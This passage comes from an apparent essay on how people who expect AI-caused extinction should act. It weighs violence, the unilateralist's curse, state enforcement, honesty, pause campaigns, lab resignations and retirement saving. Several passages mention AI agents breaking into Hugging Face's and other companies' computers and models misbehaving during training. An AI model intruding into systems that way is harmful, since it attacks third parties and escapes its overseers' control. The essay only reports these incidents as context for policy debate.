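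One person who reviewed the research on protests was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. A critic of his review suspected that few researchers would want to publish a finding that violence works. So it is less certain that attacks set a cause back than that they fail to advance it. The argument from desperation depends on attacks doing some good, so it fails if they don't advance the cause, whether or not they also set it back.

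### When a reckless plan looks rational

Not every extreme plan is as obviously useless as an attack on one executive. Suppose a bold plan has a 2% chance of saving humanity, but if it fails, it cuts everyone else's chance of success by 30%, perhaps because governments stop trusting people who warn about AI. If humanity's chance of survival without the plan is q, its chance with the plan is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.7 × q

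| Chance of survival without the plan | With the plan, if it works 2% of the time | With the plan, if it never works |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% | 7% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |

The plan lowers a 10% chance of survival but seems to nearly triple a 1% chance. It helps only if the chance without it is below about 6.4%. If humanity's real chance is 10% and a forecaster thinks it is 1%, her pessimism will lead her to make extinction more likely.

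She can also go wrong by overrating the plan. If the chance of survival really is 1%, the plan needs at least a 0.3% chance of working to be worth trying. Few people could tell whether an untested scheme has a 2% chance of working or a 0.2% chance. If it has a 0.2% chance, trying it would lower humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0.9%.

As with other gambles, doubt about her own forecast should make her more cautious. If she is 80% sure that the chance is 1%, and thinks it is 50% if she is wrong, her overall estimate is 10.8%. The plan lowers it to 9.4%.

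The formula includes only the chance of survival, so it leaves out anyone the plan injures or deceives. If the 1% and the 2% are both correct, the plan does improve humanity's chances, and someone who thinks it would still be wrong needs an argument that doesn't depend on those chances.

### If an extreme act would work

In his 2022 post on dignity, Yudkowsky gave another reason for restraint. If everything is going to fail anyway, breaking a moral rule achieves nothing, so a person might as well keep it. He described himself as relatively safe to be around while the world is ending, because he would do nothing extreme and unethical unless it would save the world, and he believed no such act existed.

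Yudkowsky argues that pessimism is a reason against extreme measures, since a forecaster who thinks the problem is too hard for thousands of researchers should not expect a crime to solve it. But his argument would give her no reason to refrain if she became convinced that a particular act would work. It also does little to restrain people who think humanity's chances are about even, because they can more easily imagine a single act changing the outcome.

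Mowshowitz says that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective." He thinks pessimists usually make the less obvious argument, that it won't work, because nearly everyone already agrees that it is immoral. He finds it absurd to treat a person as dangerous for giving only one of the two reasons.

On the view that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, a person's claim not to be killed holds even when killing them would benefit others. This view avoids the weakness in Yudkowsky's argument because it doesn't depend on whether a plan would work. But a strict rule of this kind against lying would forbid even a lie that was certain to save everyone.

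Many people would make an exception to the rule against harming others when human extinction is at stake. But an exception for an act that is certain to prevent extinction does not cover an act with a 2% chance of preventing it, which would most likely harm someone without reducing the danger. Some extreme measures need no exception because they mainly endanger the person who takes them. If someone goes on hunger strike outside an AI company's offices, the main questions are whether it will persuade anyone and whether it is worth the risk to her health.

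Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to follow firm rules. Suppose one extreme plan in 1,000 would do more good than harm. A careful person recognizes that plan, but also mistakes 5% of the bad ones for good. She approves about 51 of the 1,000 plans, and only one is justified. So when she feels sure she has found a justified exception, she is wrong about 98% of the time.

### The unilateralist's curse

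The problem gets worse when many people could act. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want the common good and can each carry out a plan alone, relying on their own judgement of it. If the plan is harmful, most members may see that, but one who overestimates its value is enough to cause the harm. Bostrom et al. call this the unilateralist's curse.

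One example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits too. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In their model, each of N people estimates the plan's value as its true value V plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is less than x, the chance that at least one person wrongly thinks a harmful plan is worthwhile is

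1 − F(−V)^N

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the chance that somebody goes ahead grows quickly with the size of the group.

| People who could act alone | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The problem arises because the highest estimate, not the average, decides what happens. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the same thing happens at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, at least in every other bidder's opinion.

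Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity". People who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They might share their evidence first. If that is impossible, each can estimate the plan's value on the assumption that everyone else rates it lower than she does. In one version of the model, a person who knows that three others could act should go ahead only if she estimates the plan's value at 1 or more. If she were the only one who could act, any estimate above zero would be enough.

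*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not support their principle. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is not a general flaw of collective action, because people who allow for their own fallibility can avoid much of it.

These objections are stronger against acts that are hard to undo. A scientist who publishes an unpopular theory acts alone, but others can test it and reject it. Nobody can undo a killing, and a ruined reputation for honesty takes years to rebuild. A would-be attacker can also see that nearly all the prominent people who share her fear reject violence. If she still thinks violence would help, she should suspect that her own estimate is wrong.

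Pessimism adds to the problem because people's forecasts also contain errors. The person who acts will tend to have both an unusually gloomy forecast and an unusually high opinion of her plan, the two mistakes that made the reckless plan look rational.

### Force used by a state

The curse also applies when one member of a group can spoil something that requires everyone's cooperation. A ban on superintelligence would have this weakness, since one country could defy it and endanger the others. Yudkowsky therefore wants governments to be ready to enforce a ban. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for TIME, he wrote that they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country outside the agreement. He thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

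Critics called this incitement to violence. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* answers that people can predict and avoid lawful force, unlike private violence, because it comes from a few known sources whose rules they can learn. Someone who pays her taxes knows she won't be jailed for tax evasion, but someone whose home is attacked at night had no rule he could have followed to stay safe. Unlike an attack on one executive, which would be useless, a law can also apply to every company and country. Yudkowsky wants Altman to live under such a law and have no other violence to fear.

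One reader of the TIME article said that treaties with clear terms and known penalties make war less likely. Another replied that threatening to bomb a country that never signed the treaty is plainly a call for violence. A commenter on another copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that allows force against a non-member that has not attacked first. The commenter added that Israel's airstrike on the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq was no precedent, because it was unlawful.

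The threat of an airstrike is a threat of violence, and people who support it should say so, as Yudkowsky does. But it differs from a private attack if governments publicly agree on the rule, announce it in advance and give the other country a chance to comply. A secret strike by one frightened president would lack these safeguards. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* notes that states can also use force unpredictably, and argues that Parliament's use of force in the English Civil War was legitimate because it upheld rules that the king was breaking.

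A gloomy forecast can also mislead governments. Suppose officials think that destroying a datacenter would cut the risk of extinction by nine percentage points and raise the risk of nuclear war by five. The strike looks justified, since extinction is worse. But if they have overestimated the risk from AI tenfold, the strike cuts the risk of extinction by only 0.9 points, and is justified only if extinction is more than five and a half times as bad as a nuclear war. Some people would say it is, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but the decision is no longer easy.

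### Telling the truth when some hearers may panic

Desperation can tempt people to lie, which seems a milder measure than violence. A researcher might exaggerate her chance of success to keep her donors, or exaggerate the danger to frighten politicians. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that if good people lie for their cause, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can no longer coordinate even with each other.

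This matters most in the situation he hopes for, when an unexpected chance of rescue appears. Suppose a researcher finds convincing evidence that a company is about to lose control of its new AI system, and she has two days to persuade the managers to switch it off. If she has raised false alarms before to get attention, they will probably ignore her.

He thinks some people overlook such effects. Asked whether to rob a bank and give the money to the poor, they count the benefit to the poor but not the damage to trust or the risk that others will copy them. He advises them to stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong. The advice is sound, but the people who most need it may not realize that it applies to them, so it is safer if everyone follows it when their calculations favor lying.

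Honesty also requires people to say how sure they are. One reader of the TIME article objected that no argument is rigorous enough to justify saying, without qualification, that everyone will die, and that the article presented an extreme expert view as typical. Another thought the article brought the public closer to the truth, since most people did not know how seriously many experts take the danger. Both readers could be right, and a writer can give an alarming forecast while mentioning that most specialists are less pessimistic.

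It is harder to decide what to do about people who may react dangerously to an honest forecast. Business Today's *Sam Altman shares family photo after Molotov attack* reports that, after the attack on his home, Altman wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". But he also said that fear and anxiety about AI are justified, according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026).

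Some critics went further and said people should stop claiming that AI could end humanity. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* replies that society can't let one disturbed person's possible reaction decide what everyone else may discuss. A movement's leaders should urge their followers to remain peaceful, but they can't guarantee that all of them will. If the danger is real, silence would also prevent the public debate that lawful action depends on.

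Mowshowitz proposes a reasonable compromise. He wants people to stop calling AI developers murderers or saying that they brought an attack on themselves, even if the speaker thinks it is true. But he defends anyone who sincerely says that building superintelligence would kill everyone, because that is a claim about cause and effect. People could then still warn others of the danger without making the accusations most likely to make someone want revenge. This won't prevent every attack, since a person who believes the forecast can work out for himself whom to blame.

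Speakers can also tell frightened people what they can lawfully do. Research on other dangers suggests that frightening messages work better when they include such advice. PauseAI argues that without peaceful outlets, people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone. Mowshowitz thinks making this argument risks inflaming the situation, perhaps because it can sound like a warning of what will happen if the group doesn't get its way. A group can avoid that by inviting people to sign a petition or write to a politician, without mentioning what they might do otherwise.

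## Turning from research to stopping development

Someone who rejects violence and sabotage can still campaign for a law. If researchers will probably not learn to align superintelligence before companies can build it, the best remaining option may be to delay building it until researchers know how to align it. MIRI worked on alignment for about twenty years before it reached this conclusion and began asking governments to stop the race to build superintelligence.

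### MIRI's change of strategy

Yudkowsky and two colleagues founded the organisation in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. It began a large new research programme in 2017, but at the end of 2020 Soares reported that the programme had "largely failed". Yudkowsky was no more hopeful about politics in April 2022. He expected Facebook's laboratory to carry on even if more careful companies stopped.

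In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, but now saw some hope in persuading the public. OpenAI's GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. Yudkowsky's 2023 article for TIME had been the magazine's most visited page for a week, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom). Bourgon still thought policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but he chose it because every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

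That can be a sensible choice even if a halt is improbable. Say a halt has a 3% chance of happening, and humanity has a 40% chance of survival with one and a 2% chance without. A team of researchers might raise the 2% to 3%, which adds just under one percentage point overall. If the same people campaigned instead and raised the chance of a halt from 3% to 6%, they would add

0.03 × (40 − 2) = 1.14 points

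An optimist who puts survival at 60% without a halt and 80% with one would expect the same campaign to add only 0.6 percentage points to the chance of survival, and would prefer research. So pessimism about alignment is a reason to campaign for a halt only for someone who is less pessimistic about how people would use the extra time.

One MIRI researcher disagreed with the change. The researcher thought that research was MIRI's greater strength, and that government advisers and regulators needed technical evidence more than the public needed philosophical arguments. A reader of the announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

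### What MIRI asks for and how it judges its results

MIRI wants an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until scientists understand such systems far better and can keep them away from careless or malicious people. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky also wanted governments to track every graphics processor sold, because developers use these chips to train AI. MIRI published a draft agreement in 2025. If governments aren't ready to sign one, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later.

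The ban would not cover all AI or last for ever. Soares wants researchers to work on specialised uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. MIRI has said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a bestseller in 2025. Late that year, during its first fundraiser in six years, MIRI told donors it was too early to be confident about the book's impact. MIRI said its conversations with policymakers had become more productive and some members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but it did not yet know how much of this would lead to action. It also wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments work.

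A potential donor asked which past projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. An employee replied that the book felt like a "slam dunk", and that the failed research programme had been the right bet although it produced essentially nothing. The employee could give outsiders little help predicting how future projects would go. These answers are candid, but they leave donors to rely on MIRI's own judgement. Book sales and meetings are also poor measures of progress towards a treaty. Better measures would be the number of governments that pay for ways to verify a halt, or the number of legislators who sponsor a bill.

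### Is alignment research too slow?

By the end of 2024, MIRI believed that alignment research, including its own, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended work on the most advanced AI. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says that its researchers could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

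The argument for a halt is that alignment research is slow, not that alignment is impossible. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work. Someone who thinks alignment will never be possible should want a permanent ban, because a temporary halt would have no lasting benefit.

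How much a delay helps depends on its length. If alignment needs between 0 and 50 more years of research, with every length equally likely, and superintelligence is five years away, researchers have a 10% chance of finishing in time. One extra year raises this to 12%, and a 20-year halt raises it to 50%. But researchers who can't experiment on stronger systems may learn more slowly. If each year of the halt is worth only half an ordinary year, the 20-year halt raises the chance to only 30%.

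Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people are clever enough to solve alignment even with more time. They would use a halt to find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the enhanced people. One reader thought serious enhancement was many decades away. If so, governments would have to maintain the halt for at least that long.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk, doubted its pessimism. She pointed out that Yudkowsky had first developed his argument about AI that programmers would write by hand, and had reached the same conclusions about neural networks. Modern systems learn from human writing, which might make them share more human values than he expected. A MIRI employee answered that the argument had always been mainly about how capable a system is and how precisely anyone can specify its goals, not about the type of AI. The reply is coherent,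 but it means that good behaviour in today's systems will do little to persuade MIRI.

A person can want more time without giving up on research. Paul Christiano, whose proposals Yudkowsky dismissed in 2022, now leads a group working on a theoretical backup plan in case present alignment methods fail, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, calls existing fixes "promising but partial" and thinks developers should probably slow down now. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if they were to build AI as fast and as easily as they could. He gives no figure for the course he expects, but still calls the risk exceptionally high.

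### Could everyone agree to stop?

No company can slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whether or not the other stops, so a promise to stop fails unless somebody enforces it.

Companies that fear extinction may be in an easier position. Suppose one of them puts the risk of extinction at 20% if it builds superintelligence first, 30% if a rival does, and 5% if both wait. Racing lowers the risk if the rival is racing, but raises it from 5% to 20% if the rival is waiting, so the company should wait if its rival does. Two companies with these beliefs would keep an agreement to wait as long as each could see that the other was keeping it. A company that thinks its own system carries a risk of only 4%, or that cares mainly about profit, would race in either case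 and would have to be forced to stop.

This explains why employees of the leading AI companies asked for tools to coordinate the pace of AI development before they asked for a pause. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that it had 1,224 signatures and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signers feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that its abilities would advance faster than people could control. They wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting a common pace.

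The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter did not call for a stop. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. This is close to MIRI's off switch, and Mowshowitz said the letter noticeably raised his hope that humanity would survive. But a company can support building such tools while expecting never to use them. Experts had agreed easily on conditional pauses before. In a survey of 51 experts that *Coordinated Pausing* cites, 93% thought companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreeing on when a capability is dangerous enough, and on who decides, is much harder.

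The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a report on catastrophic AI risk for the US government, don't expect a treaty. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie calls one a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects a deadly accident to change the politics, and imagines a month-long power cut that kills two million people. The American and Chinese presidents might then agree directly to stop, but no one could yet check with confidence that China had stopped. The brothers therefore want the US government to prepare enforcement tools now.

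In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) objects to waiting for another warning, because this works only if an accident frightens governments without wiping out humanity. The two positions still call for some of the same work, since a ban would need verification whether governments adopt it before or after a disaster.

Politicians are divided on the question too. In a September letter, state legislators behind three laws on advanced AI wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). In Congress, Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But her fellow Democrat Josh Gottheimer wanted to keep building infrastructure to stay ahead of China. *AI Tech Brief* reports that many senior Democrats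 privately preferred not to propose a law on frontier AI until the next Congress, when they expected to control the House.

### Does blunt pessimism win support?

Many people tell pollsters that they want development to stop. When campaigners published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence, their own poll found that 64% supported its terms and 5% wanted to carry on as before. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites a September 2026 poll in which a majority, including a majority of Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt. In another poll, 63% believed that superintelligence could destroy humanity.

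MIRI had expected a worse reception, and its staff now find strangers more aware of the danger than before. Its warnings may not be the reason, because by September 2026 the public had also read about AI agents breaking into other companies' computers. It takes little effort to tell a pollster that you support a halt to AI development, and people who do may still base their vote on rents or healthcare. They may also want a halt because they fear for their jobs or distrust the companies. That helps the campaign, since its supporters don't have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

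It also means campaigners don't have to prove MIRI's strongest claim. One critic on an online forum complained that MIRI's defenders argue for the reasonable-sounding claim that superintelligence would be hard to make safe, while the book claims that building it would kill everyone. The second claim is much easier to attack. A government that accepted only Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade would already have a strong reason to prepare a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares should still say what they believe, but a legislator who thinks they are too pessimistic can support the same bill.

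Tone may matter too. One reader liked Bourgon's calm interviews and found Yudkowsky's TIME article unprofessional. But the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tests messages about AI, reported fairly good results from its own tests of the article. One article isn't enough to show which style works better over several years of lobbying, when the same officials have to stay willing to talk.

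### Leaving a laboratory or staying

Employees of AI companies can try to slow the race by refusing to take part. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts him with Hubinger, who publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed at Anthropic.

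In his resignation posts, Coxon described the usual argument for staying. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they think they have to get there first. Staying also lets employees study systems that outsiders never see, and they may be the first to notice that something is wrong. If they resign, the company will probably replace them with people who worry less.

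He rejected this argument as an arrogant gamble that a private company has no business taking. In his view, anyone who joins the race to speed up alignment should be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He feared that pressure to move fast would make teams skip steps, and that exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China would serve as an excuse.

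Coxon and Hubinger may both have chosen well, because their jobs differ. Pretraining makes AI systems more capable, so a pessimist who works on it adds to the danger they fear, while an alignment researcher who resigns reduces the amount of safety work. Resigning from either job has little direct effect if the company can hire someone nearly as good. Coxon acknowledged that his departure would not slow the race by itself, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

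Resigning gained him an audience, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The posts were also more believable because he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. Later resignations will probably attract less attention, so a researcher shouldn't count on the same response.

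The July letter was persuasive for the opposite reason, since its signers still worked at the companies. If everyone who feared extinction had resigned years ago, only the least worried would be left to sign. But managers have little reason to listen to worried employees who will never leave. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that Coxon urged his former colleagues to "call for different conditions", which they can do without resigning. Someone who stays could write down in advance what would make her resign, such as a major training run without outside evaluation. Otherwise she may accept each new risk because it is only slightly worse than the last.

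### Was a halt as hopeless as it looked?

In the summer of 2026, the leading companies paused some of their work. Axios reports that Sam Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of reinforcement learning and a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run, which OpenAI lifted on 28 August. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

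On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that countries cooperate. He committed Anthropic to the first of these whether or not others followed. Townhall reported that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed him within days. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after further incidents, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

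The White House did not join in. On 29 September Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside checks. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that he had ruled out slowing AI development. Townhall's columnist welcomed the accord partly because it avoided a complete stop, fearing that a stop would let China catch up. The columnist proposed instead that companies devote at least 75% of their computing power to serving users, leaving less for AI that improves itself. That might slow the most dangerous work, but it would not limit how capable the next system could be.

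These events count against part of Yudkowsky's 2022 forecast, which said that nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger. Four years later, executives were repeating those people's warnings. Even Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Common Dreams reports that he wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path", though he did not call for a halt.

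The other part of the forecast, that a rival would carry on if the careful companies stopped, has not been properly tested. The summer pauses lasted weeks and covered only some of the work. Each company chose its own terms, usually after its own systems had misbehaved, and nothing obliged competitors to pause too. A two-week stop to repair security doesn't show that a company would stop for ten years because alignment remains unsolved.

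A forecaster should therefore become somewhat more hopeful. Suppose she gave a lasting halt a 2% chance and thinks the letter, the essay and the pauses were three times as likely if such a halt is achievable as if it isn't. Her estimate should then rise to about 6%. That is still low, but in the earlier example a three-point rise in the chance of a halt was worth more than the research team's whole contribution.

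A campaign for a halt might still have failed in 2022. Coxon thought that warnings like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more feasible. The attack may have been what Ladish calls an out, and MIRI had a draft agreement ready when it happened. Politicians may not have long to use this opportunity. Geoffrey Hinton has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, and the senior Democrats who want to wait for the next Congress would let the first months of that year pass without a bill.

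## Savings, children and peace of mind under a high risk estimate

A high p(doom) also affects personal decisions, such as how much to pay into a pension or whether to have a child. In November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety specialists how likely they thought an AI disaster was and whether their worries had changed how they saved. Their forecasts were a poor predictor of what they do with their money.

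### Six forecasts and what the forecasters do

The estimates and choices in the table come from two summaries of the interviews, one in Mint and one in the Greek newspaper Ημέρα (*Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;*, 2026). The two middle columns show what each forecast implies if the risk is the same every year. They are based on all of Mowshowitz's 70% risk falling within the next 20 years, although he expects only most of it then, and on Gleave's "several decades" meaning 30 years.

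| Expert | Estimate | Risk per year | Chance of escaping for 20 years | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Over 50%, potentially within 5 years | At least 12.9% | At most 6% | No retirement planning |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% within 10 years | At least 6.7% | At most 25% | Stopped saving |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% within 100 years | 6.7% | 25% | Saves as much as he can |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% in his lifetime | 5.8% | 30% | Plans much as he would anyway |
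| Adam Gleave | 15% over several decades | 0.5% | 90% | Saves more |
| Andreas Kirsch | No figure for extinction | – | – | Changed nothing |

Soares's and Yampolskiy's forecasts imply almost the same risk, although they look far apart. Someone with a 50% chance of surviving each decade has a 1 in 1,024 chance, or about 0.1%, of surviving ten decades. Yet Yampolskiy pays the maximum into his pension, while Soares has paid in nothing for about ten years.

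The forecasts also cover different events. Krueger, Soares and Yampolskiy meant extinction. Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, and Mowshowitz included lesser catastrophes, whose survivors might badly need their savings. Yampolskiy's figure assumes that humanity doesn't change course, and Krueger's apparently does too. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, thinks extinction is more likely than not unless governments act. Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind, thinks a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 is quite likely within five years without proper precautions, but he told Business Insider that he is optimistic if people listen to the pessimists.

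Business Insider acknowledged that six people can't represent a whole field. Others have made the same choice as Soares. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also expects humanity to be gone by the time he would retire.

### How the risk of extinction discounts savings

Suppose there is a 50% chance of extinction within ten years and the risk is the same in each year. If h is the yearly risk, then

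(1 − h)^10 = 0.5, so h = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) = 6.7%

Money that someone plans to spend next year is then worth 6.7% less to her than it would be without the risk, because there is a 6.7% chance that she won't be alive to spend it. Money she plans to spend in ten years is worth 50% less, and money she plans to spend in 20 years is worth 75% less.

Investment returns make up for some of this. A 45-year-old who invests 1,000 dollars at 5% a year after inflation will have about 2,650 dollars at 65. If she has a 25% chance of being alive to spend it, the expected amount is about 660 dollars, so saving is worthwhile only if a dollar will do her at least one and a half times as much good at 65 as now. That could easily be true if she would otherwise be poor at 65. If the danger lasts only ten years and then disappears, her chance is 50% and the expected amount rises to about 1,330 dollars, more than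 she put in.

A simple model shows how far she should cut back. Assume that doubling her spending always does her the same amount of good, that retirement will last half as long as her remaining working life, and that she has no savings or pension yet. If p is her chance of living to enjoy retirement, the best share of her income to save is

p/(2 + p)

This comes to 33% if she is certain to reach retirement, 20% if p is 50%, and 11% if p is 25%. If p is 6%, the most that Krueger's forecast allows over 20 years, she should still save about 3%. A high risk of extinction is therefore a reason for her to save less, but not to stop saving altogether.

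Her existing savings can change that. If p is 25%, she should stop adding to them once they are worth an eighth of her future earnings. Without the risk, she should continue until they are worth half. Soares may therefore be right to stop if he has enough already, but someone with the same forecast and no savings would be wrong to copy him. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that he still has a 401(k), an American workplace pension account, from his time at Google. People generally can't pay into a former employer's account, but Soares also said that he isn't currently saving for retirement at all.

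### Yampolskiy's reason for saving

Yampolskiy told Business Insider that a 99.9% chance of extinction leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and that he would rather not be poor in that case. Taken literally, this is a weak reason to save. If he had only one chance in 1,000 of living to spend the money, each dollar would have to do him 1,000 times as much good then as now for saving to be worthwhile. Twenty years of growth at 5% would reduce this to about 380 times. In the simple model, he would therefore have to expect to live on about 1/380 of what he spends today. For someone who spends $60,000 a year, that is about $160 a year, and few professors expect to live on so little.

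But his forecast covers a century, and he only needs to reach retirement. If the risk is spread evenly, there is about a 25% chance that humanity survives the next 20 years. Saving is then worthwhile, after allowing for investment growth, if a dollar in retirement would do him at least one and a half times as much good as a dollar now. The forecast would rule out saving only if nearly all the risk came before he retired.

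His forecast applies only if humanity doesn't change course, which also strengthens his case for saving. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity changes course, and an 80% chance of survival if it does. That alone gives humanity an 8% chance of surviving the century, 80 times the 0.1% he used. Saving is a sensible choice for him, and the argument for it is much stronger than the one he gave.

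### The cost of being wrong

Soha's *Chuyên gia an toàn AI ngừng tiết kiệm hưu trí*, a Vietnamese article, argues that it is safest to keep saving. If AI kills everyone, money won't matter, and if it doesn't, people who stopped saving will be much worse off. This argument leaves out the value of using the money earlier. Someone who saves 10,000 dollars a year from 40 to 50 and then dies with everybody else has given up 100,000 dollars that she could have enjoyed or given away. As stated, the argument also implies that she should save every spare dollar, however small her chance of retiring.

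For most people, spending a little less during a comfortable career still does much less harm than being poor at 80. Someone who saves too much can also correct the mistake by spending more later, unless a catastrophe happens first. Saving too little is harder to correct. If the same woman saves nothing for those ten years and no catastrophe happens, she will be about 261,000 dollars short at 65, assuming a 5% return. To catch up, she would have to save about 22,100 dollars a year from 50 to 65 instead of 10,000.

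Someone who takes a short-term risk seriously could keep part of her savings in an ordinary investment account, so that she can use the money if the danger grows or she finds a cause that needs it. This avoids the penalty that American retirement accounts usually charge for early withdrawals, but gives up some of their tax advantages.

Another reason Mowshowitz keeps planning is that it gives him and his family security and peace of mind, Mint reports. He gets those benefits as soon as he saves, so he would have had them even if humanity went extinct in 2040. His 2023 post *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* recommends living a normal life and avoiding drastic changes that can't be undone. He thinks this is better for people's minds, keeps them in touch with friends and colleagues, and prepares them in case the future turns out to be normal. He also pointed out that advanced AI might take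 much longer to arrive than many people feared, for instance if developers run out of training data.

Three years later he puts the risk at about 70% and has not changed his mind about retirement. Living a normal life is good advice for avoiding panic, but it should not stop people from making changes they could easily reverse. A person can cut her pension contributions for a year, or use her holidays to volunteer, without losing her friends or her career.

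### What else the money could do

How much someone should save also depends on what she would otherwise do with the money. If she would spend it on a better car, saving to avoid a poor old age is clearly better. If she believes that a donation now could help prevent extinction, giving the money away may be better even if she has a good chance of reaching retirement. Krueger told Business Insider that he had given up enormous financial rewards to work on AI risk, so if he saves little, that is not simply a failure to plan.

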